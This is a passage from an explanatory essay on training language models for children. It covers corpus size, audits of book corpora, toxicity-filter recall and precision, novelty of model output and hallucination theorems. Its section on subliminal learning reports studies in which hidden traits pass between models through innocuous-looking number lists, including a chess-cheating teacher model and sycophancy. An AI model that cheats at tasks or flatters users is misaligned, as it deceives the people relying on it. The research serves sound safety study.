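| Corpus | Approximate tokens | Equivalent in books of 13,000 tokens |
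|---|---|---|
| KidLM | 68 million | 5,200 |
| BabyLM, main track | 133 million | 10,000 |
| SimpleStories, English | 600 million | 46,000 |
| LittleLearner | 88 billion | 6.8 million |

KidLM searched the web for good children's writing and found less than a thousandth as much text as LittleLearner has. It suggests training on the same books repeatedly, which would help. But even on the generous assumption that a model learns as much from the tenth reading as from the first, the builder would need 680,000 books, with permission to use each one still in copyright.

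A model that only continues simple stories can be trained on far fewer than 88 billion tokens, as TinyStories showed. The shortage of curated text becomes serious when the builder wants a model that can answer a child's questions about volcanoes, fractions and Ancient Egypt. Builders can then filter a huge web collection, as Li and colleagues did for LittleLearner, and accept that some unsuitable pages may get through. Or they can have a general model write the text, which may pass on some of that model's traits. Either way, nobody will have read the whole corpus before training starts.

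### Skills that depend on other skills

Even with enough text, a narrow corpus might leave out something a model needs in order to learn the rest. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) built an artificial task to show how this could happen.

The task uses strings of zeros and ones. The first four digits are switches, and the other 64 are data. Each switch is assigned four positions in the data, which the network must learn from examples. If only one switch is on, the network must determine whether that switch's four positions contain an odd or even number of ones. If all four switches are on, it must do the same for all 16 positions together.

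Someone who can already solve the simple problems has an easy way to solve the harder one. Suppose the four groups contain 1, 2, 3 and 0 ones. Two of the groups have an odd count, and two odd numbers add up to an even number, so the answer is "even", which matches the actual total of six. A network that has learned the four simple skills only has to combine four answers.

Without them, finding the right positions is very hard. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, compared with roughly 635,000 ways to choose four. Finding only some of the positions doesn't help. A network that has found 15 of the 16 can still do no better than chance, because the last digit decides whether the total is odd or even.

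Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks only on the hard problem, and none had learned it after two billion examples. They trained 40 others on an equal mixture of the hard problem and the four simple ones. Only a fifth of these examples showed the hard problem, but 27 of the networks learned it, usually within 200 million examples. Networks with two internal layers learned faster than networks with one, which fits the idea that the first layer works out the simple answers and the second combines them.

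The experiment shows that broad training can determine whether a model learns a narrow skill, but not how often this happens outside the laboratory. The researchers call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad collection of text. Odd-and-even problems are an extreme case because learning part of the solution doesn't improve a model's predictions. In language, a model that has learned only that a noun usually follows "the" already predicts the next word better than one that hasn't. TinyStories and the two sets of Llama stories also show that small models can become fluent without broad data.

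Another reason the result may not count heavily against children's books is that the experiment's narrow training data contained the hard problem without the easy ones. A corpus of children's books keeps the easy material and leaves out what builds on it. Narrow training seems riskier for a specialist model, such as one trained only on advanced physics papers, which take arithmetic and everyday reasoning for granted and rarely explain them.

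If a narrow skill requires broad training, a builder could train a general model first and then remove what isn't wanted. Michaud and colleagues tried this by pruning, which means deleting parts of a trained network. In their tests on handwritten digits and language models, pruning-based methods tended to produce better small specialist models than training from scratch or distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs.

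Pruning did not always remove the unwanted skills, however. In networks that had learned two separate families of odd-and-even problems, the same neurons often served both. When the researchers deleted as many neurons as they could while preserving the network's skill at one family, a little extra training often restored part of its skill at the other. Pruning removed the unwanted skill more cleanly when they first trained the network with a penalty that pushed unneeded connections toward zero. Someone who pruned a general model into a children's storyteller would have to check that the adult material was gone and that a little more training could not bring it back.

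## Is a curated corpus free of what it is meant to exclude?

Many of the children's books that are free to use are old, and ideas about what suits a child have changed since they were written. These books may therefore contain unsuitable material, even though they seem safer than filtered web pages or generated stories because somebody wrote each of them for children.

### What children's stories contain

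Bhandari and Brennan (2023), in *Trustworthiness of Children Stories Generated by Large Language Models*, collected 132 stories for readers aged three to thirteen. Of these, 122 were old, mostly folktales and fairy tales from Project Gutenberg, and ten had appeared since 2000. They scored every sentence with Detoxify, a program that rates text from 0 to 1 for general toxicity and for narrower categories such as threats, insults and "identity hate" (attacks on people for the group they belong to). The old stories were more toxic on every measure. The modern ones still contained some toxic sentences, often because the plot called for a threat or an insult, but no identity hate.

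Bhandari and Brennan compared percentages of sentences, so the old stories didn't score worse simply because there were more of them. But ten modern stories could easily contain no identity hate by chance, and another ten might contain some. The study is therefore stronger evidence that old stories need checking than that modern stories can go unchecked.

The researchers also gave the openings of the old stories to two general models, OPT and LLaMA, and let them write the rest. The more of an old story a model was given, the more toxic its continuation tended to be, even with no further training.

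Other patterns are visible only across many texts. *A Moral- and Event- Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* (2022) describes a study of picture books published between 1995 and 1999, in which male characters seldom cared for children or bought groceries and never did household chores. Deleting sentences wouldn't fix this, because there is nothing wrong with a story in which a mother washes the dishes. Whoever builds the corpus can only correct the pattern by adding books in which fathers do housework too.

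Builders also have to decide what counts as unsuitable. Tsai, Oraby and colleagues (2024), in *PG-STORY*, drew up five categories for children under ten:

- profanity and slurs
- sex and nudity
- violence and scariness
- alcohol, drugs and tobacco
- discrimination and bias

These categories are broad. "Violence and scariness" includes weapons, dangerous activities and intensely frightening scenes, so anyone applying it strictly to a corpus would have to exclude "Little Red Riding Hood", in which a wolf eats a grandmother. The researchers also asked people to judge each whole passage before its individual sentences, because context can change what a sentence means. "The footsteps stopped outside her door" is harmless in a story about a surprise party but frightening in a ghost story.

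### A book corpus that differed from its description

A short description can reveal little about a corpus, as with BookCorpus. Its creators described it as 11,038 free books, each longer than 20,000 words, by "yet unpublished authors". Developers used it to train more than thirty influential language models, including Google's BERT, OpenAI's first GPT model, and RoBERTa, which other researchers later turned into KidLM.

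Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, examined the files years later. They found at most 7,185 different books, some of them in as many as five copies. Ninety-eight files were empty, and 655 were shorter than the supposed minimum of 20,000 words. The "unpublished" authors had self-published their books on the website Smashwords, many with a notice forbidding anyone to redistribute them.

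The corpus was also skewed toward romance, which made up 26 percent of the books, and 600 books were filed under "Vampires". The opening pages of one romance carried a warning that it was for readers of 18 and over and might include explicit sex, drug use and violence. Bandy and Vincent searched the corpus for words on a widely used list of obscenities and found them in 984,028 of its 74 million sentences, or about 1.3 percent. A random sample of these sentences contained mild swearing, but also pornographic dialogue and hateful slurs.

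The BookCorpus audit shows that a builder can't safely judge a corpus by its name and a few summary statistics. Someone who added BookCorpus to a children's corpus because "it's all books" would have added the romances too. BookCorpus's creators never promised a collection fit for children, so including the romances wasn't a failure to keep adult material out. Bandy and Vincent couldn't be certain that their copy matched the one every developer used, but its word and sentence counts matched the published figures exactly.

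### How filters work, and what they leave behind

Builders can't read every document, so they rely on automatic filters. The simplest is a word list, which removes any document or sentence containing a listed word. It takes little compute to run and anyone can inspect it, but it misses cruelty expressed in ordinary words and discards some harmless pages.

A trained classifier, such as Detoxify, is a smaller model that has learned from examples people labeled as acceptable or unwanted. It scores each new document, and the builder removes those that score above a chosen threshold. Builders can also use a general language model to judge each document. This approach is flexible because they can describe what they want in plain words, but it takes a lot of computation for a large corpus. They often have the large model label a sample and then train a smaller classifier on those labels.

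Two numbers describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of all unwanted documents that the filter removes. Precision is the share of removed documents that really were unwanted:

recall = unwanted documents removed ÷ all unwanted documents

precision = unwanted documents removed ÷ all documents removed

Tsai and colleagues measured both on posts, comments and video transcripts from Reddit, Twitter, Wikipedia and YouTube. They tested Detoxify, a similar free service called Perspective API, and a classifier they had trained themselves with children in mind. When the two general tools flagged something, they were right at least 97 percent of the time, so their precision was excellent. But they caught only about 41 percent of the unsafe text. Recall also varied greatly by category:

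| Category | Perspective API | Detoxify | Classifier trained for child safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity and slurs | 68% | 66% | 92% |
| Sex and nudity | 68% | 66% | 87% |
| Violence and scariness | 24% | 24% | 82% |
| Alcohol, drugs and tobacco | 32% | 31% | 50% |
| Discrimination and bias | 61% | 61% | 93% |

The general tools missed about three quarters of the violent or frightening text, probably because their makers built them to catch abusive comments. Bhandari and Brennan relied on Detoxify, so their stories may contain more frightening material than the scores indicate. The specialized classifier did far better, but its training text came from the same sources as the test text, so it might do worse on fairy tales.

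Tsai and colleagues also had ChatGPT 3.5 label a sample of 100 texts as safe or unsafe. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for their own classifier and 65 percent for each of the general tools. ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably do better.

Even an excellent filter misses many unwanted documents when the corpus is large. Suppose a builder starts with a billion documents, of which 1 percent, or 10 million, are unwanted. A filter with 99 percent recall removes 9.9 million and leaves 100,000. At 500 words each, that is 50 million words, as much text as the KidLM corpus.

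Precision suffers too when unwanted documents are rare. The child-safety classifier caught 97.8 percent of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 3.9 percent of safe ones. With the same error rates, it would do the following to the builder's billion documents:

| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted documents | 9.8 million | 220,000 |
| Acceptable documents | 38.6 million | 951.4 million |

Only about 20 percent of the removed documents would be unwanted. Precision was 98 percent in the researchers' test because unsafe text was at least as common there as safe text. A builder who looks only at precision on a balanced test will badly underestimate how much good text the filter removes.

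The same arithmetic applies to another of their results. They had ChatGPT write children's stories from 85 prompts, and their classifier flagged 52 percent of the stories as inappropriate. Suppose one flagged sentence was enough to flag a whole story, and errors on different sentences were independent. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.9 percent of safe sentences would then flag about 55 percent of harmless 20-sentence stories. Without human readers to confirm the flags, the result is weak evidence that the stories were unsuitable.

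Builders can lower the filter's threshold so that it removes more doubtful documents, which raises recall but lowers precision. They can also run a second filter. If it had 99 percent recall and its errors were independent of the first filter's, only 1,000 of the 100,000 documents would remain. But two classifiers trained on similar examples tend to miss the same documents, such as cruel stories told in simple words.

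Checking the result by hand is hard. With 100,000 unwanted documents left among nearly a billion, a reader would need to read about 10,000 documents to expect to find one. Someone who checked 1,000 would find none about nine times out of ten.

Unwanted text can also appear in a document that is otherwise worth keeping. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter single tokens because filtering whole documents means either discarding the good text or keeping the bad. Limiting a corpus by date doesn't avoid the problem, since an old book may come with a modern introduction.

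### Learning French from scraps

Whether these remnants matter depends on how much a model can learn from them. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which Radford helped create. Its developers trained it on English documents, but some of these contained a few words of French, such as a writer's remark that "Je ne suis pas un imbecile". The developers could still get some basic French out of the model with a suitable prompt. Rathi and Radford take this as a sign that models can learn from short passages inside documents about something else.

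French is probably relatively easy to learn from leftover text. The same common words and constructions turn up in scraps from many documents, so each scrap helps the model make sense of the others. Writers of English also tend to translate or explain the French they quote. A stray sentence about one step in making a poison gives a model much less help with the remaining steps. The GPT-2 case shows that a model can pick up part of an ability from material its builders thought they had left out, but not that every remnant is enough to teach something useful.

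A model may need even fewer examples to learn a spiteful tone than to learn French. If it has read thousands of gentle stories, it already knows how characters speak to each other, and a few hundred spiteful conversations could teach it to use the same words spitefully. None of these studies measured how many it would take.

### Traits hidden in generated text

A builder who has a model write the corpus can specify the contents in advance and discard any story that breaks the rules. But in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a trait to another through text that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

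The basic experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers take a language model and give it a system prompt such as "You love owls." This is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, for example, it might add 654, 823, 571 and so on.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. Then they ask it to name its favorite animal.

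The student often names the teacher's favorite animal, although it was trained only on numbers. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that named the cat as its favorite animal. The students gave the same answer between 3 and 87 percent of the time, depending on the fine-tuning method.

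The 3 percent came from full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter. The 87 percent came from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. A model's parameters are arranged in large grids. In a grid of 4,000 by 4,000, full fine-tuning can adjust 16 million numbers separately. LoRA builds its change to the grid by multiplying two much thinner grids, whose width is called the rank. At rank 1, each thin grid has 4,000 numbers, so LoRA can adjust only 8,000 in total.

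Feng and colleagues hypothesize that a more restricted student picks up more because it has too few adjustable numbers to memorize the lists. Training would then settle on a simpler change that makes all of the lists a little more likely, such as a liking for cats.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, examined the models' activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. They found that the cat prompt shifts the teacher's activations in a consistent direction, and that training on the numbers the teacher wrote shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Adding the student's shift to an untrained copy made that copy favor the animal too, and reversing the shift in the student removed more than half of the effect.

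### How reliable is the effect?

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect was strongest at middle LoRA ranks, disappeared under full fine-tuning, and did not appear at all in Llama 3.1. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student trained with Qwen's usual system prompt named the wolf in 50 percent of its answers when that prompt was present, but in only 13 percent when the prompt was empty, compared with 9 percent for the original model.

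Feng and colleagues dispute the claim that LoRA causes the effect. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (which controls how large each adjustment is) for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each rank, the lowest ranks showed the strongest transfer. Full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference strongly when they used 500,000 different number lists, but much less when they repeated 10,000 lists many times. However, they chose the learning rate that produced the strongest preference in each case, so their main figures show how large the effect can be, not how large it usually is.

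How often student models pick up a teacher's trait also depends on the trait. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of a teacher that favored the color crimson named it as their favorite in 65 percent of answers, while students of a teacher that favored owls named the owl in only 9 percent.

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed between copies of the same base model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They supported this with a mathematical argument that if teacher and student start with the same parameters, then under certain conditions, training the student to imitate the teacher on any text moves the student's parameters in roughly the same direction the teacher's had moved. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues further that the transfer requires a shared starting point.

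Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this condition on small open models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. They compared each student with control students, which had trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase in those cases:

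| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer can therefore occur without a shared starting model, but it is usually much weaker. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student became worse at predicting ordinary text.

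Tang and colleagues also tested where the preference was hidden by replacing the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher had started a list with each number. This kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. Earlier researchers working with larger models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. When the preference lies in how often each number appears, an inspector could read every list separately and find nothing to remove.

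### From favorite animals to stories

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed on traits more complicated than a fondness for owls from one model to another. They trained a teacher model to count letters in a string of words, then had it answer unrelated requests. They removed anything to do with counting letters or spelling and trained a student model on the remaining 11,000 answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27 to 44 percent, while a control student trained on the original model's answers did not improve. With a different version of LoRA, accuracy reached 60 percent.

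In another experiment, the researchers altered a teacher model so that it cheated in a chess game it couldn't win honestly, for example by changing the positions of the pieces. Student models trained only on this teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the original model. In this experiment, the students learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible next tokens, which contain more information than the finished lists.

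None of these researchers trained a new language model on a teacher's stories, as Eldan and Li did for TinyStories. The small TinyStories models started from random parameters and shared no starting point with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so subliminal transfer like that seen with numbers would probably be weak. Tang and colleagues also found that models early in pretraining acquired very little from a teacher, even one that could pass its preference to more fully trained models.

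Stories can also carry a preference through the meaning of their wording. Feng and colleagues describe experiments on "phantom transfer", in which a teacher model that favors, say, the United Kingdom answers ordinary requests. Researchers removed every answer that mentioned the country and had a language model look for subtler signs of the preference. Student models trained on the remaining answers still acquired it, even when they came from a different model family than the teacher. Later researchers traced this to faint hints in the text that people and language models could often recognize. A reader might therefore catch such hints in a story corpus, but only when looking for that particular preference.

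The number experiments are more relevant to a builder who adapts an existing model. Suppose the builder takes an open model, prompts one copy to be warm and flattering, and has it write bedtime stories. The builder deletes any story that contains flattery and fine-tunes another copy on the rest. Both copies started with the same parameters. Dubiński and colleagues list sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with the user, among the traits that other researchers have already passed on subliminally. The finished model might praise a child's wrong answers even though no character in its training stories did.

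## How can a model produce something that was in none of its training texts?

Saying that a sentence was not in a corpus can mean that the corpus lacked its exact wording, the idea it expresses, or the material needed to work out that idea. Probably no picture book contains the sentence "Nobody likes you, and your mother is not coming back," and a careful corpus builder may also have removed every scene in which a character tells a child anything similar. But the books still contain mothers, people who leave and animals that nobody likes, so a model trained on them has what it needs to write the sentence. By contrast, picture books contain neither a recipe for a nerve agent nor the chemistry needed to work one out.

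Leaving particular wording out of the training texts does very little to stop a model from producing it, because the model can assemble it from ideas and language patterns elsewhere in those texts. Leaving out that material too does much more, but it is also much harder to check.

### Almost every long sentence is new

The 1,500-word vocabulary discussed earlier allows about 6 × 10^31 ten-word strings. The two million English stories in SimpleStories contain roughly 450 million words, so they contain at most 450 million ten-word sequences, one starting at each word. Even if only one possible string in a billion billion made sense, there would be about 58 trillion sensible strings, more than 100,000 times as many as the stories could contain.

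These figures show how many new sentences are possible, but not how often models write them. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) measured this for Pythia, a family of open models, in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*. They built a searchable index of Pythia's whole training corpus of 334 billion tokens. Then they had the largest model (12 billion parameters) write 500 texts without a prompt, and searched the index for every sequence of tokens in those texts. For comparison, they ran the same search on Reddit posts and scientific papers that people had written after the corpus was collected.

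| Length of sequence | New in Pythia's text | New in later human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Nearly all of the longer sequences were new, though Pythia repeated its corpus somewhat more than people did. Many of the copied passages were software licenses and standard pieces of code. One 64-token extract from a license appeared 45,000 times in the corpus. Larger models copied more than smaller ones, and models copied more at low temperatures. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduced the share of new ten-token sequences from 93 to 71 percent.

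*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) reports a similar pattern in smaller models, where most sequences of five or more words were new. When those models had trained on a collection of Wikipedia articles, however, only 2 to 3 percent of their word pairs were new, compared with 6 percent in human text. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the larger models and corpora in their own study may explain the difference between the two studies' results.

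New wording can still express an old idea. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, therefore compared meanings. They used programs that turn a passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The novelty of a text is then one minus its similarity to the closest passage in the training corpus:

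novelty = 1 − (highest similarity to any training passage)

Raw similarity scores are hard to interpret because two scientific papers will resemble each other more than two random web pages do, whoever wrote them. The researchers therefore divided each model's score by the typical score for human writing outside the corpus. A result of 1 means the model's text is as close to the corpus as new human writing is, and a higher result means it is closer.

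In tests of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data, text generated without a prompt was closer to the training corpus than human writing was, especially in short passages. The models also reused training material over much longer stretches than studies of exact wording had found. Counting the strings that don't appear in the training data therefore exaggerates how original a model is.

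Similarity of meaning is an imperfect measure too. Nonsense scores as highly original because nothing in the corpus resembles it, so Davydov and colleagues counted only correct answers in some of their tests. The score also can't show whether the corpus contained the parts of an idea, since these may be spread over many passages that are each quite different from the result.

### Material that comes from the prompt

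A model can produce something absent from its training texts if the user supplies it, like the durian in the story about Jack. The model can likewise repeat a swear word that a child types, provided its tokenizer can represent the word. In-context learning also let a model trained only on text from before 1931 write a little Python.

Davydov and colleagues found some indirect evidence of how much the prompt matters when they had the SmolLM models continue the first 1,000 tokens of Reddit posts and scientific papers from outside the training data. The continuations consistently differed more from the training corpus than text the models wrote without a prompt, and SmolLM's were about as original as human writing. The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from copying the prompt, though, since an unfamiliar topic could lead a model to write something new without taking any phrases from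 the prompt.

Prompting a model with text from its training data can make it copy more. When Merrill and colleagues gave Pythia the first 100 tokens of a training document, the average run of copied tokens grew from 6.2 to 7.6. The longest copied passages became longer, but most of the text was as new as before.

A prompt can also introduce a false assumption. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true continuation. A model that only continues text will probably list some names. Likewise, if a child asks a toy why the moon is made of cheese, the toy's model may give a reason even if all its training text is accurate. To prevent this, the builder would have to restrict what the child can say or train the model to question false assumptions.

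### Old parts in new combinations

Most of Pythia's output was new in a fairly modest way, because it joined familiar pairs of tokens into unfamiliar sequences. About 92 percent of the neighboring token pairs in its output had occurred in the corpus, but 93 percent of the ten-token sequences had not. Eldan and Li's story model did much the same with instructions when it followed a combination that the researchers had removed from its training data.

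A model can recombine both words and the parts of events. Suppose a corpus of stories has 200 characters, 200 actions, 200 objects and 200 places, which can form 1.6 billion possible events. Two million stories with ten different events each would describe at most 20 million of them, or a little over 1 percent.

Most of the other events are harmless or silly, such as a duck painting a spoon in a castle. But picture books also contain kittens, ovens and children who put things into other things, and a model could combine these into "Tom put the kitten in the oven". However, what goes into the ovens in these books is nearly always bread or cake, so a model trained on enough such scenes should give "kitten" a low probability at that point in the sentence.

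A storytelling model has to handle combinations it has never seen, or it could only retell the books it was trained on. Pretraining doesn't mark any of these combinations as forbidden, so a builder who wants to exclude the ones that would upset a child needs some other method, such as post-training or a filter on the finished story.

### Facts that no document states

If a builder deletes every statement of a fact, the remaining documents may still imply it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes experiments on whether a model can work out such a fact during training. In one, the researchers fine-tuned a general language model on documents that gave only the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. Afterwards, the model could identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it. The researchers gave it no distances in the prompt and did not let it write out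 any reasoning first.

Together, the documents contained enough information to identify the city, although no single document did. A city about 340 kilometers from London could be anywhere on a large circle around London. If it is also about 880 kilometers from Berlin, it must be near one of the two points where that circle crosses a similar one around Berlin. Only one of those points, at Paris, is about 1,050 kilometers from Madrid.

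Other experiments used the same design with different kinds of hidden fact. A model trained only on the results of single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. Models trained on pairs of numbers could describe the rule connecting them and apply it backwards. For example, if the pairs are 2 and 7, 5 and 16, and 10 and 31, the rule is to multiply the first number by three and add one, and applying it backwards to 22 gives 7.

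The researchers also found this kind of inference unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complicated rules. The model in the Paris experiment had already learned a good deal of European geography in pretraining. A model trained only on picture books would lack the geography needed to interpret the distances, so the same documents would probably teach it very little.

Children's books leave some things unsaid that a model could work out from ordinary knowledge. Suppose a builder removes every passage that says parents fill the stockings at Christmas. The corpus might still have one story in which a father hides a toy train in a wardrobe, and others in which parents creep downstairs on Christmas Eve or a child recognizes the wrapping paper. An adult reader would immediately infer that the parents fill the stockings. The city experiments don't show whether a small model trained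 from scratch would make the same inference, but a builder couldn't rule it out by checking that no passage states the fact.

The problem is more serious for a technical corpus. If a developer removes a dangerous recipe from a collection of chemistry textbooks but leaves the general chemistry, much of the knowledge needed to reconstruct the recipe remains.

### Doing better than the sources

A model can also exceed the abilities of everyone whose work it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on records of chess games and found that it could sometimes play better than any of the players in them. They proved that low-temperature sampling can cause this, and their experiments supported the explanation.

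It works rather like a vote. Suppose that in some position 40 percent of players find the best move, while the rest make one of six different mistakes, each with a share of 10 percent. A model that imitates these players perfectly will also give the best move a probability of 40 percent. Lowering the temperature then shifts probability toward the most popular move, which is the best one. But if all the weaker players make the same mistake, the mistake is the most popular move, and lowering the temperature makes the model play worse:

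| Chance of playing the best move | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other 60% make six different mistakes | 40% | 73% | over 99.99% |
| The other 60% all make the same mistake | 40% | 31% | 2% |

The model can therefore play better than any one of the players while making only moves that at least one of them would make. The players together had the necessary knowledge, even if no single player had all of it.

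A similar effect could help a children's model. If the books' authors make different spelling mistakes, for instance, a low temperature should remove most of them. But it would also strengthen any habit the authors share. If girls sew in 60 percent of the stories that give them a hobby and climb trees in the rest, a model at temperature 0.1 would have them sew about 98 percent of the time, which is a more old-fashioned picture of girls than the books give.

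### Why true text still leads to false statements

Kalai and Vempala proved that, under certain conditions, even a model trained only on true statements must sometimes invent facts. These false but plausible statements are usually called hallucinations.

Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a particular child ate for lunch last Tuesday, that a reader can't work out from the rest of the corpus. Suppose a corpus contains a million true sentences of this kind, and a fifth of them state a fact that appears only once.

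A statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate predicts how often new facts will appear. If a fifth of the sentences so far state a fact that appears only once, then about a fifth of future sentences will probably state a fact that has not appeared yet. Facts seen exactly once could easily have been left out of the corpus, so there are probably many similar facts that were left out.

The theorem applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things occur. A calibrated weather forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain on many days will see rain on about 30 percent of them. Since about a fifth of real sentences describe lunches that are missing from the corpus, a calibrated model has to give roughly that much probability to missing lunches. But the corpus doesn't show which of those lunches happened, and far more of them never happened than did, so nearly all of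 that probability goes to false statements.

The simplest version of the result, which holds for at least 99 percent of training sets, is:

hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n

Here n is the number of training documents. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated, and there are a million false statements about lunch for every true one, counting every combination of food, place and company. With a million documents, the bound is 0.20 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, so at least 19 percent of the model's statements about lunch will be false.

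Kalai and Vempala assume that the documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change, that each contains at most one such fact, that the training text has no errors, and that there is no prompt. These conditions mostly make it easier for a model to avoid errors than it is in practice, which strengthens the result. The result also requires that false versions greatly outnumber true facts and that the facts missing from the corpus are about equally likely, though a weaker form of the theorem relaxes the second requirement. For example, if most children ate the same lunch every day, a model could learn the pattern and would be less likely to invent a lunch.

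The theorem therefore does not predict arithmetic errors, because arithmetic follows rules. It also does not predict errors about facts that the corpus repeats many times. Models do make both kinds of error, but for other reasons.

For a closed corpus, this theorem depends on how often each fact is repeated. Replacing unreliable web pages with a children's encyclopedia removes many false statements that a model could copy, but the model may still produce false statements of its own because the encyclopedia may give some facts, such as the birthday of a minor king, only once. Builders also usually delete duplicate documents, which could increase the share of facts that appear only once.

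### When a model should say "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the result to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

Their argument is that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. They turn a language model into a judge by having it accept any statement whose probability is above a certain threshold, which is one divided by the number of possible errors. They then test the judge on a mixture of true statements and randomly chosen errors, half of each. In the simplest case, without prompts, the result is:

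error rate ≥ 2 × (share the judge gets wrong) − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − (miscalibration)

For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong. The threshold is 1/364, which is slightly higher than 1/365, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. It is wrong about all of the true statements and none of the errors, and since half the statements it judges are true, it is wrong half the time. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. A random guess would be wrong about as often, 364 times out of 365.

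For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues reach much the same bound as the earlier theorem. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 percent of birthday facts wrong. Their argument also covers errors with other causes. For example, a model that looks only at the previous two words can't tell whether to continue "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". If half the sentences are about men and half about women, the model will be wrong at least half the time, however good its corpus is.

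False statements can still be avoided in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed database of answers and a calculator could respond "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. The theorem doesn't apply to such a program because it isn't calibrated. Post-training can also make a language model respond "I don't know" more often, but developers often judge their models by tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

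The researchers propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer and setting the penalty for errors to match. If it should answer only when it is more than 90 percent sure, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nine. A model that is 80 percent sure would score an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9, or minus one, by answering, so it should say "I don't know" and score zero. A developer could use this rule when rewarding a children's model for its answers. It might have made LittleLearner less likely to describe Schrödinger's cat as having two faces.

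### Learning to write without learning the rules

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, asked the more basic question of whether a program that sees only examples of a language can produce new sentences that belong to it. They define a language as any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences.

"Language Generation in the Limit" describes the problem as a game. An opponent secretly picks a language from a possibly infinite list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each string, the program has to produce one that belongs to the language and hasn't appeared yet. Nobody tells it whether it succeeded. The program wins if, after some finite number of rounds, everything it produces is valid and new.

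Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one program can win this game for every possible list, even though Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that no program can always work out which language the opponent picked. Generating valid strings is easier than identifying the language. Suppose the only candidates are the set of all strings and the set of strings with an even number of letters. If every string so far has had even length, the program can't be sure which language is right, but it can keep producing new strings of even length, which are valid in both.

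With an infinite list, the program can't just use the first language that contains all the examples, because that language may be too large. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that the program could not detect this mistake, since every later example would also fit the larger language. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines the solution. The program keeps a sequence of candidate languages that contain all the examples, each lying inside those before it, and produces strings from a language far along the sequence. Eventually the right language joins the sequence, and every language after it lies inside it, so the program's strings are valid.

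To avoid invalid sentences, the program may use an increasingly small part of the language. It could end up writing valid sentences about ducks forever without writing any about geese. According to Kalai and colleagues, later theorems show that for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

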